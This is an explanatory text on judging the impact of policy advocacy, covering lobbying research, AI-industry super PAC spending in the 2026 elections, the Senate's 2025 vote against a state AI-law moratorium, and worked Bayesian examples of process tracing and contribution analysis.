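In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated how lobbying affects whether bills pass. Kang collected data on energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it, then built a model in which supporters and opponents each decide how much to spend, taking the other side's decision into account. This addresses the problem of opposing campaigns cancelling each other out.

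Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by a statistically significant but very small amount, yet estimated the average return on lobbying at over 130%. Such a small effect can produce a high return because policies can be worth so much to the firms concerned. For example, if a company spends $1 million on lobbying over a tax provision worth $500 million to it, a 130% return requires an expected benefit of $2.3 million. The lobbying produces that benefit if it raises the provision's chance of enactment by 0.46 percentage points, a change that an outside observer would almost never notice.

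The return depends on the model's assumptions about how firms decide what to spend, and it is a private return. A foundation lobbying for a public benefit can use the same calculation, but it must put its own value on the policy.

### Agendas and votes

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where interest groups' positions on individual bills are public. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups lobbied against it. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it did not win over the legislators on the committees responsible for the bills.

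The result for opponents is more convincing, because groups have most reason to oppose a bill that looks likely to pass. If their lobbying did nothing, the bills they opposed should do better than average. Supporters' lobbying is harder to interpret, since groups also lobby for bills that are already advancing. The finding about agendas may help explain why the randomised experiments, which mostly counted public support and often left out party leaders, found so little effect from professional lobbyists.

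More recent research confirms that the legislators lobbyists target already differ from other legislators. In *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, Serlin and You (2025) studied lobbying of Congress on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. Federal disclosures do not say which legislators a group contacted, so Serlin and You inferred contacts from the campaign contributions of the group's lobbyists. They found that conservative groups lobbied legislators whose districts were more conservative on the issue. A legislator who votes as the lobbyists want may therefore just be following the district's views.

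Serlin and You then modelled how legislators would have voted without lobbying. They found that lobbying had small effects on votes, moving legislators slightly closer to opinion in their districts. Legislators who were lobbied on an issue also tended to have more success advancing legislation on it, with weaker evidence that they had less success on other issues. This suggests that lobbyists may affect how their allies spend their time more than how legislators vote. But contributions are an imperfect measure of meetings, and a model of votes cannot include bills that never came to a vote.

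### AI money in the 2026 elections

Groups can also try to change who sits in the legislature. An American super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising about candidates but may not give them money. AI companies and their executives used super PACs on a large scale in the 2026 midterm elections. CNBC (2026) reported in July that they were betting the spending would let them influence the AI bills then taking shape in Congress.

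The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. Its backers include the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, mainly attacked candidates they linked to the industry.

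*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to November 6, with $27.9 million from groups wanting lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups wanting stricter rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on December 3, so the early November totals are provisional. Figures for Leading the Future's spending on the South Carolina Senate race also differ, with $3.2 million in the federal filings that Gage used and $4.8 million in press reports.

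Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. They spent $50.7 million on them, by Sledge's count, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The table gives the general election results that Gage reports, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

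| Network and approach | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, supporting | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost | Moskowitz won |
| Public First, supporting | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposing | Nine targets lost | Gomez lost |

Among the candidates whom the two large networks supported, party predicted the result far better than the source of the money did. All five Democrats won, compared with one in eight Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support.

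### What "11 for 11" leaves out

All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Gage reports this as a record of "11 for 11" but warns that most targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing. The 11 losses involve only ten candidates, because both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican in the Ohio Senate race.

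To turn a record into an estimate, an evaluator needs each target's chance of losing without the advertising. The number of losses to credit to the campaign is then

actual losses − the sum of those chances.

All nine Republican targets lost, but the campaign's effect depends on how likely they were to lose anyway. If each had a 50% chance of losing without the campaign, 4.5 of them would be expected to lose anyway, and the campaign could account for the other 4.5 seats. If each had a 90% chance, 8.1 would be expected to lose anyway, and the campaign could account for only 0.9 of a seat.

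The higher baseline looks closer to the truth. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the day after the election, listed results for twelve competitive races that had attracted money from AI or cryptocurrency groups. Republicans lost eleven of them, including eight of the nine in which neither Tomorrow Together nor Guardrails Alliance had targeted the Republican.

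All nine targeted Republicans lost, as did eight of the nine who were not targeted. Only one of the 18 candidates won, and chance alone would put that winner in the untargeted group half the time. This comparison is more informative than the winning streak, but it is crude. Most of the untargeted races were for the Senate, while most of the targeted ones were for the House, and in one of the nine, Public First had run its own campaign against the Republican.

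The case of Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat among the targets, is harder to explain by a Democratic wave. His race in California was still too close to call on November 4, as were two of the Republican targets' races, in Montana and Arizona. Advertising that moves one voter in a hundred can decide a race that close, so the campaigns are most likely to have made a difference in these three. Finding out whether they did would require evidence about the voters in each race.

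A group can also raise its win rate by supporting candidates who are already safe. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the other 18. The overall win rate was therefore 91%, but it was 56% in the races where the money had a chance to matter. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

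The lower figure is not an estimate of impact either, because a group that enters only very hard races may win few of them and still have changed the outcome of several. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI super PACs are "following signals" when they choose races, but analysts rarely know what those signals were.

### The New York primary

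The largest fight over a single candidate took place in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts total spending by the super PACs supporting him at $19 million.

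Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 35% to 39%. According to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), the district's retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the state's governor supported Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Rogelberg reports that people expected Lasher to win.

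Leading the Future could claim that its attacks defeated Bores, and Public First could claim that its support brought him close to beating a favourite. The result doesn't support either claim over the other. The table illustrates this by giving Bores's margin over Lasher, in percentage points, under two invented sets of assumptions. Only the last row shows the actual result.

| Who spends on the AI side | If the advertising is powerful | If the advertising is weak |
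|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −4 | −4 |
| Only Leading the Future | −12 | −5 |
| Only Bores's supporters | +4 | −3 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |

The margin by which Bores lost is consistent both with the AI groups' attack advertising being powerful enough to change the result and with it being so weak that he would have lost whatever they did.

It is also uncertain which row is the right comparison. Public First formed to counter Leading the Future, and its supporters might have spent much less on Bores if nobody had attacked him. In that case, without Leading the Future's money, much of the money supporting Bores would be gone too. He would be in the first row, four points behind, and the attack would have changed nothing even if the advertising was powerful.

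A different winner might not have changed policy much either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he said he would not take his cues from either company. A donor who cares about how the district's representative votes on AI should therefore compare Lasher's record with the one Bores would probably have had.

### A better comparison

An evaluator could compare the targeted districts with others that resembled them before the advertising began. The two groups should be similar in past voting, whether the incumbent was running, the candidates' own fundraising and independent forecasts. The evaluator would then compare how much the vote margin had changed since the previous election, which is more informative than comparing who won.

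Suppose the margin moved nine points towards the Democrats in nine districts where a group spent money, and eight points in 18 similar districts where it did not. The estimated effect of the money is one point, which would change the winner only where the Democrat won by less than one point. If the swing typically varies by about four points between districts, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the plausible range for the effect runs from about −2 to +4 points. A group with nine targets will find it hard to demonstrate an effect unless it is very large.

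Polls can reduce the uncertainty about how much advertising changed a candidate's support. A polling firm would interview voters shortly before the advertising starts and again after several weeks, both in the targeted district and in a similar one that sees no advertising. Subtracting the change in the second district from the change in the first removes the national trend. The samples must be large, because with 600 voters in each poll, chance alone can move a candidate's support by almost six points between two polls in the same district, which is more than most advertising campaigns are likely to produce.

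Districts without the message were also hard to find in 2026. *The AI Election* (2026), from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races with advertising about AI or the power of the technology industry, mostly from Democrats. Voters in an untargeted district may therefore have seen much the same attack in a candidate's own advertising. Voters were also turning against the industry for their own reasons, and rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

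Many advertisements from the AI networks did not concern AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Even if such advertising won a seat, the victory would be little evidence of what voters want done about AI.

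### Seats won and legislators deterred

A super PAC may spend money on a race mainly to influence legislators who are watching it. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will attack anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry, and Public First promises to support those who do. If 20 legislators quietly drop their AI bills after watching the attacks on Bores, the spending has had a large effect that doesn't appear in election results.

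Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's money can decide whether a new member supports a bill that the PAC's donors oppose. A researcher would test for this deterrent effect by looking at bills sponsored and votes cast rather than seats won. One approach is to compare members who plan to run again with members who are retiring, before and after Leading the Future's launch. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws came a month before the launch, so it can be part of the baseline.

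If the share of members sponsoring AI regulation fell from 20% to 15% among those running again and rose from 20% to 22% among those retiring, the estimated deterrent effect would be seven percentage points. But members running again also have to face voters, who had become hostile to data centres, while retiring members do not. The estimate therefore combines the effects of fearing the super PAC and fearing voters. In 2026 these effects were probably in opposite directions, so pressure from voters could have hidden a real deterrent effect.

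Primary dates offer a way to separate the effect of a possible funded challenger from other influences on members of Congress. States hold primaries between March and September, and a member in a safe district has much less to fear from outside money once the primary is over. If such members became more willing to sponsor AI bills just after their own state's primary, while colleagues still awaiting theirs did not, the threat of a funded challenger would be the most likely explanation.

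Deterrence can also wear off. After the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit for removing him. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them and that Brown's win has weakened it. If that is right, legislators should have become more willing to oppose the industry after November 2026, including those in races where it spent nothing.

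## Process tracing

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. Evaluators use it to explain why a particular bill passed or failed, which comparisons across many bills or districts cannot do. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, treating the suspects as hypotheses and the clues as observations.

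The evaluator starts by listing possible explanations for the outcome, including those in which the campaign had no effect. She then works out what each one predicts about documents, timing and testimony, preferably before seeing any of the evidence, and checks those predictions against what she finds.

A committee aide's draft of the breach-reporting bill contained the same definition of a breach as a briefing from two grant-funded analysts. The aide may have copied the definition from the briefing or from another country's law. If the aide copied the briefing, no draft older than the briefing should contain the definition, and the wording should match the briefing even where the analysts phrased something clumsily. If the aide copied the foreign law, the wording should match that law, and the definition might appear in drafts older than the briefing. A diary entry showing that the aide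 met the analysts does little to distinguish these explanations, because the meeting could have taken place in either case.

### The four tests

Process tracers traditionally sort evidence into four tests, based on how likely they would be to find it if the claim were true and how likely if it were false.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it shifts the odds a little but is not decisive. For example, the aide might have met the analysts twice in the month before writing the draft.

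A hoop test looks for something that almost has to be there if the claim is true. In this case, if the analysts sent their briefing after the aide wrote the definition, the claim is almost certainly wrong. Evidence that they sent it earlier would keep the claim alive but not confirm it, because other people were probably sending the aide material at the time too.

A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a committee draft that repeats the analysts' typing error. Finding such an error strongly supports the claim, but failing to find one weakens it only slightly, because aides usually correct typing errors.

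A doubly decisive test looks for evidence that is expected if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false. A full editing history, showing who pasted in each phrase and from which file, might qualify. Single tests this strong are rare in social science, according to Collier, though researchers can sometimes get the same result by combining several weaker ones.

The same clue can serve as a different kind of test depending on the researcher's assumptions. One suspect in the Holmes story is a timid man. A detective who believes that timid men never commit savage murders will treat his timidity as a failed hoop test and clear him, while one who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw-in-the-wind test. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree.

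### Updating from a prior of 30%

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Suppose an evaluator estimates, before looking at the details of the case, a 30% chance that a campaign changed the outcome. This is different from the baseline probability of the bill passing. The odds that the campaign changed the outcome are 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

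She first runs a hoop test, looking for evidence that is 95% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. If she finds it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. The odds rise to 0.68, a probability of 40%. If she doesn't find it, the ratio is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, and the probability falls to 5%.

Now suppose she starts again from 30% and looks for a smoking gun, which she has a 30% chance of finding if the claim is true and a 3% chance of finding if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to 81%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, and lowers the probability to 24%.

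| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | 30% becomes, if found | 30% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 3% | 93% | 2% |

The result also depends on the starting probability. If the evaluator starts from 12%, the figure for the earlier campaign that added four points to a bill's chances, the same smoking-gun evidence raises the probability only to 57%.

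### Building a strong test from weak clues

Few evaluators will find evidence as distinctive as a shared typing error. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) suggests how to construct a strong test from more ordinary evidence. The aim is to strengthen contribution analysis, a six-step method for building and challenging a contribution claim. In the paper's invented example, a programme trains teachers to support girls better, and girls' test scores rise. But a garment factory that employed many of the girls has closed, so their scores may have risen because they had more time to study.

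The evaluator begins with hoop tests, which both explanations pass. If the training helped, many teachers should have received it, and girls should not be complaining widely about their teachers. If the factory's closure helped, it should have left the girls with free time instead of other work.

To find a smoking gun, the evaluator spells out in detail how the training would have worked. Teachers would have liked it and changed their lessons in the specific ways it recommended, and girls would connect their new interest in school to those changes. Any one of these could have happened for another reason, but all of them together would be a surprising coincidence if the training had no effect.

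Suppose there are five such details, each 80% likely if the training contributed and 50% likely if it did not. If the details are independent, the chance of finding all five is 33% if the training contributed and 3% if it did not. Each detail alone is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, but finding all five gives a ratio of about ten, which would raise a prior of 30% to 82%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. An energetic new head teacher might have improved the lessons, raised the teachers' enthusiasm and interested the girls in school. If the five details always occur together, finding all five is no more informative than finding one, and the probability rises only to 41%. Evaluations of campaigns are especially prone to this problem, because five allies who credit a group with a victory may all have read the same press release.

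Both explanations are right in Befani and Mayne's example. One part of the training needed extra study time, which girls had only because the factory had closed. Evidence for one cause therefore need not count against another. Befani and Mayne report how confident they are that the programme contributed, but do not claim to measure how much.

Christian Aid (2015) noted in a guide based on work in Bangladesh that there were still few examples of evaluators using the method on real programmes. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, then set out a version called contribution tracing, which has explicit criteria for deciding what data to collect and how strongly the data support a contribution claim. They illustrate it with an evaluation of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Contribution tracing's main attraction for a funder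 is that evaluators who commit to the criteria in advance have less room to interpret whatever they find as a success.

### Where the probabilities come from

One objection to these calculations is that the probabilities are made up. The 3% in the smoking gun example matters most and is the hardest to judge, because few people could say from experience whether a coincidence happens 3% or 10% of the time. If the true figure is 10%, the likelihood ratio drops from ten to three, and the evidence raises the probability to 56% instead of 81%.

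One difficulty is that "the claim is false" can mean many different things. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is very surprising if the killer was a stranger, but much less so if the killer was the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. They therefore compare a claim with one specific alternative explanation at a time. They also define testimony as "this source said X" and ask how likely the source would be to say X under each explanation, since people with a stake in the answer may say it whichever explanation is true.

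They tried the method on a 2005 Chilean tax reform, in which the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had trapped the opposition. Its presidential candidate had been blaming the government for inequality, and the president responded by publicly challenging the opposition to help abolish the subsidy. The full analysis covers three rival explanations and six observations. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of Fairfield's explanation for two of the observations and two of the rivals.

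| Evidence | Compared with "Chile's party system encourages consensus" | Compared with "the right's supporters had less to lose by 2005" |
|---|---|---|
| Officials said the government had considered the change several times before and dropped it because the right resisted | 1,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| The former president and a finance official said the challenge forced the right to agree | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

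The first observation is very strong evidence against the consensus explanation, because the party system had been the same on the earlier occasions. It is barely evidence against the other rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman treat the two statements in the second row as a single piece of evidence, because a president and his finance ministry would have seen events the same way.

If the three explanations start out equally likely, these two observations raise the probability of Fairfield's to 95%. A reader who thinks politicians would tell this flattering story whether or not it was true can set the second row to 1 to 1, which lowers the probability to 67%. The numbers are still subjective, but a reader who gets 95% and one who gets 67% now know that they disagree about whether to believe the former president and his official, which they could investigate.

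Fairfield and Charman are cautious about their own method. They warn that numbers can disguise vague judgements with "false precision", that a day or two of training isn't enough to learn the technique, and that their analysis of this one reform ran longer than the original article, which covered four. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett, 2022), a review of their later book, is more enthusiastic and repeats a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway. Both positions seem compatible with the modest practice of putting numbers on the two or three most important pieces of evidence, trying other values, and reporting whether the conclusion still holds.

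### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to stopping American states from regulating AI. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee released its own version, tied to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers also supported it.

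On the last weekend of June, the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the original version. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. By the end of Monday, the deal had failed and Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the amendment at around 4:30 the next morning, July 1.

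The margin makes the moratorium's chances look worse than they were. Thom Tillis was the only senator to vote against the amendment, according to the news aggregator Particle.news, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Senators have little reason to keep voting with their side once they can see it will lose.

A more useful question is whether the amendment would have had a majority without a given group's work. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if the other 47 senators voted to remove the moratorium, the amendment needed only four Republican votes. A group made the difference if fewer than four Republicans would have been willing to vote for the amendment without that group's work.

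| Possible cause | Evidence it predicts | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | Republican senators object before the final weekend and cite their own states' laws and funding | Officials from both parties objected, and Republican senators raised these points |
| Child-safety and creators' groups | Negotiators offer concessions on these subjects, and Blackburn withdraws after the groups reject the text | The compromise had exemptions for child safety and artists' likenesses, but private contacts with Blackburn on the Monday remain unclear |
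| AI safety groups | Undecided Republicans use these groups' arguments or draft text | Senators' reported reasons concerned deepfakes, jobs, children, consumers and states' rights |
| Collapse of the compromise | Enough senators would have accepted the five-year version, then changed their minds when Blackburn withdrew | The timing fits, but there is no public count of votes for the five-year version |

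The evidence is strongest for state officials. Inside Privacy reports that the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) says that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules and disliked the risk to broadband grants, and that the provision had struggled to get enough support. This evidence passes only a hoop test. A senator can want to protect her state's law without a governor telling her to, so the objections would probably have looked much the same if the officials' letters had changed nobody's mind.

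The compromise is good evidence that child safety and artists' rights mattered to Blackburn, whose vote Cruz needed. It is weaker evidence that campaign groups were responsible, because she may have cared about both subjects anyway. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes her referring to those who "need these protections the most", which is consistent with both pressure from the groups and her own convictions. Records of whom her office spoke to on the Monday, and in what order, would help to separate the two explanations.

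Suppose an evaluator starts with a generous 30% probability for the claim that the moratorium would have survived without the AI safety groups. None of the senators' reasons in the table concerns catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a sensible safety group would also have talked to senators about children and deepfakes. If the chance that no senator would cite catastrophic risk is 60% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, the probability of the claim falls from 30% to 22%.

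Any of the groups might have brought about the collapse of the compromise, so it is not an alternative to the other causes. Cruz probably would not have offered concessions if he already had the votes for ten years, so the compromise suggests that the original version was short of votes. The crucial question is whether the five-year version was short of votes too, which a party vote count from that Sunday night could answer. If four Republicans were already committed to removing even the shorter moratorium, then Blackburn's reversal, and everything that led to it, affected only the size of the majority.

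Vote counts, calls and messages between offices are mostly private, and missing records weaken tests that would otherwise be decisive. In the earlier hoop test, failing to find the evidence reduced the probability from 30% to 5%. If there is only a 50% chance that the record has survived and the evaluator can get it, failing to find it reduces the probability only to 24%. An evaluator should estimate how likely she was to find a document before she treats its absence as strong evidence.

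There may also be explanations that nobody listed. Axios notes that senators were rushing to pass the budget bill before the July 4 recess. Republican leaders may have decided that a disputed AI provision wasn't worth the delay and told their members to drop it. Bayes' rule divides 100% among the listed explanations, so leaving this one out inflates the probabilities of the others. The omission doesn't affect the likelihood ratio between two listed explanations, which is a good reason to publish these ratios alongside any final percentage.

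The victory also did not end the attempt to override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block some state AI laws for three years. The block would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", and the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government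 block unsafe models.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, these drafts offer federal safeguards in exchange for limits on the states. The vote may have caused that change, or the politics of AI may have shifted for other reasons. If Congress overrides state laws in, say, 2027, the people who defeated the moratorium will have gained about two years of state regulation, plus any improvement in the federal terms. The vote left nearly 100 state AI laws in force, by Reason's count, so two years could still matter a good deal.

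### Showing that a step happened and showing that it mattered

Even a complete record may not show what would have happened without the effort. An evaluator may prove that analysts briefed an aide, that the aide copied their definition into a bill, and that the bill then passed. Without the briefing, the aide might have found the same definition elsewhere, or the bill might have passed with a different one.

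Humphreys and Alan Jacobs's formal approach in *Mixing Methods* (2015) deals with this directly by sorting cases into types according to what would happen with and without the cause. For a campaign and a bill, the types are the four kinds of session in the earlier table of 100 sessions. Fairfield and Charman find this more complicated than necessary for explaining a single case, and object that the types carry no information about mechanisms. For a funder, though, the types have an advantage over "the best explanation of the reform" because they are defined by the counterfactual.

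An example in Humphreys and Jacobs's *Integrated Inferences* has a cause, a middle step and an outcome, which for the bill are the briefing, the definition in the draft and the bill's passage. In the model, there is a 40% chance at each link that the first event makes the second happen, and a 20% chance each that the second happens regardless, that it never happens, and that the first prevents it. An evaluator who knows only that there was a briefing and that the bill passed should put the chance that the briefing caused the passage at 39%. Learning that the definition was in the draft raises that chance only to 44%, because four different histories fit what she has seen.

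| Would the definition have been in the draft without the briefing? | Would the bill have passed without the definition? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 44% |
| No | Yes | 22% |
| Yes | No | 22% |
| Yes | Yes | 11% |

The bill's passage depended on the briefing only in the first row. Each link has a two-thirds chance that the first event was needed for the second, and multiplying two-thirds by two-thirds gives the 44%. Even if the evaluator had documented every step, the figure would be 30% with three such links and 9% with six. *The Use of Clues*, a set of slides by Humphreys, describes this as "long chains leak". A theory of change that runs from a grant to an effect in the world has about six links.

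Process tracing is better at exposing false claims of influence than at confirming true ones, because a missing step changes the probability more than a step that is found. If the evaluator finds that the definition was never in the draft, the probability drops from 39% to 25%, whereas finding it there raises the probability by five points. In another model, from *Process tracing*, a chapter of an online guide, finding the middle step raises the probability that the cause produced the outcome from 12.8% to 15.0%, while learning that the step did not occur reduces it to zero.

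Under the model, seeing the definition in the draft is strong evidence, a smoking gun, if such definitions rarely get into drafts without a briefing and bills rarely pass without such definitions. An evaluator can check both conditions by looking at other bills, which would give her likelihoods some basis beyond intuition. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, also note that measuring the steps between a cause and an outcome can narrow the range that experimental data leave for the probability that the cause produced the outcome in one case.

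The most useful documents for judging whether an outcome depended on a group's work are often about the alternatives: the text the aide would have used otherwise, the other groups offering the same argument, or a senator's position before anyone contacted her. Suppose an email shows that a wavering Republican used an AI safety group's memo when deciding to oppose the moratorium. The email might be ten times as likely to exist if the group helped persuade the senator as if it didn't. If an evaluator applied that ratio to the claim that the moratorium would have survived without the group, the claim's probability would rise from 22% to 74%. But the senator had also heard from governors and attorneys general, and other Republicans were already opposed, so the email would be nearly as likely if the group's work had made no difference to the result. With a more realistic ratio of 1.5, the probability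 rises to 30%.

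## Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis is a method for cases in which many actors push for the same outcome and the evaluator has no comparison group. For example, state officials, child-safety groups and AI safety groups all opposed the 2025 moratorium, and an evaluator cannot observe what the Senate would have done if one of them had stayed silent.

John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's Office of the Auditor General, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that he first wanted to help managers make better use of monitoring data they already had, and that he still thought counterfactual designs were the best way to establish causes. From about 2008 he grew sceptical of treating those designs as a gold standard and came to present contribution analysis as an alternative for complex programmes.

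### The six steps

Mayne set out the steps of contribution analysis in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a four-page 2008 guide for an agricultural research initiative. We can illustrate them with the claim that a committee aide took the breach-reporting bill's definition of a breach from two grant-funded analysts.

The first step is to set a question precise enough to answer. "Did our grant make a difference?" is too broad, but an evaluator can investigate whether the briefings helped get this definition into the committee's draft. She also decides how sure the funder needs to be, lists the other likely influences, and checks whether an effort of this size could plausibly have made an important contribution. Two analysts could plausibly have supplied a definition but are much less likely to have won the final vote. Mayne advises evaluators to think again before spending more money on an implausible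 claim.

In the second step, she writes out the theory of change, with the assumption behind each link and the risk that it fails. The link from briefing to draft assumes that the aide needed a definition and trusted the analysts. The risk is that the aide had already found a definition elsewhere. Mayne separates results a programme controls, those it influences directly through contact with people, and those it influences only indirectly. The analysts control the content of their briefing, can influence the aide directly, and have only indirect influence on the vote, so the evidence is usually weaker towards the end of the chain.

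The third step is to gather existing evidence on whether each result occurred, whether the assumptions held, and how strong the other influences were. For the bill, this evidence would include dated drafts, records of meetings, other groups' submissions and earlier research on how aides write legislation.

In the fourth step, the evaluator turns the evidence collected so far into a contribution story, a short account of how the effort helped, and criticises it. She marks which links have good evidence and which are merely plausible, and asks the people involved whether they accept the account. In the fifth step, she looks for new evidence on the weakest links, usually through interviews, surveys or case studies. In the sixth, she revises the story, and if it still has serious gaps, she returns to the fourth step.

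Mayne considers a causal claim reasonable if the theory of change is sound, the group did what it planned, the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has assessed other influences. The evaluator must either show that those influences were minor or acknowledge what they contributed.

An evaluator has to check fewer steps in the causal chain when earlier research has already established some of them. If a programme vaccinates children, she can count the vaccinations and rely on earlier research for the immunity that follows. Counting policy briefings isn't enough, because no research shows that a briefing reliably changes a law.

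### Causal packages

Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, defined a contributory cause as a necessary part of a causal package that was enough to produce the result. Suppose that the breach-reporting bill passes if either of two packages is complete:

(briefing **and** sympathetic chair **and** recent data breach) **or** (industry draft **and** deal between party leaders).

The briefing alone would not pass the bill, but the first package would not be enough without it. If that package produced the law, the briefing was a contributory cause. Philosophers call a factor like this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient package.

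This differs from asking what would have happened otherwise, because a contributory cause can have a counterfactual impact of zero.

| Situation | Was the briefing a contributory cause? | Would the bill have failed without the briefing? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first package was complete, and the second would not have formed | Yes | Yes |
| The first package passed the bill, but the party leaders would otherwise have made their deal | Yes | No |
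| Only the second package was complete | No | No |

An evaluator can get from one question to the other with a short calculation:

chance that the effort made the difference = chance that it contributed × (1 − chance that another route would have led to the same outcome).

Suppose she is 90% sure that the briefing contributed. If it did, she thinks there was a 70% chance that the party leaders would have passed the bill without it. The chance that the briefing made the difference is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A report that the briefing "contributed" would probably be correct, but it could lead a funder to think the chance was much higher than that.

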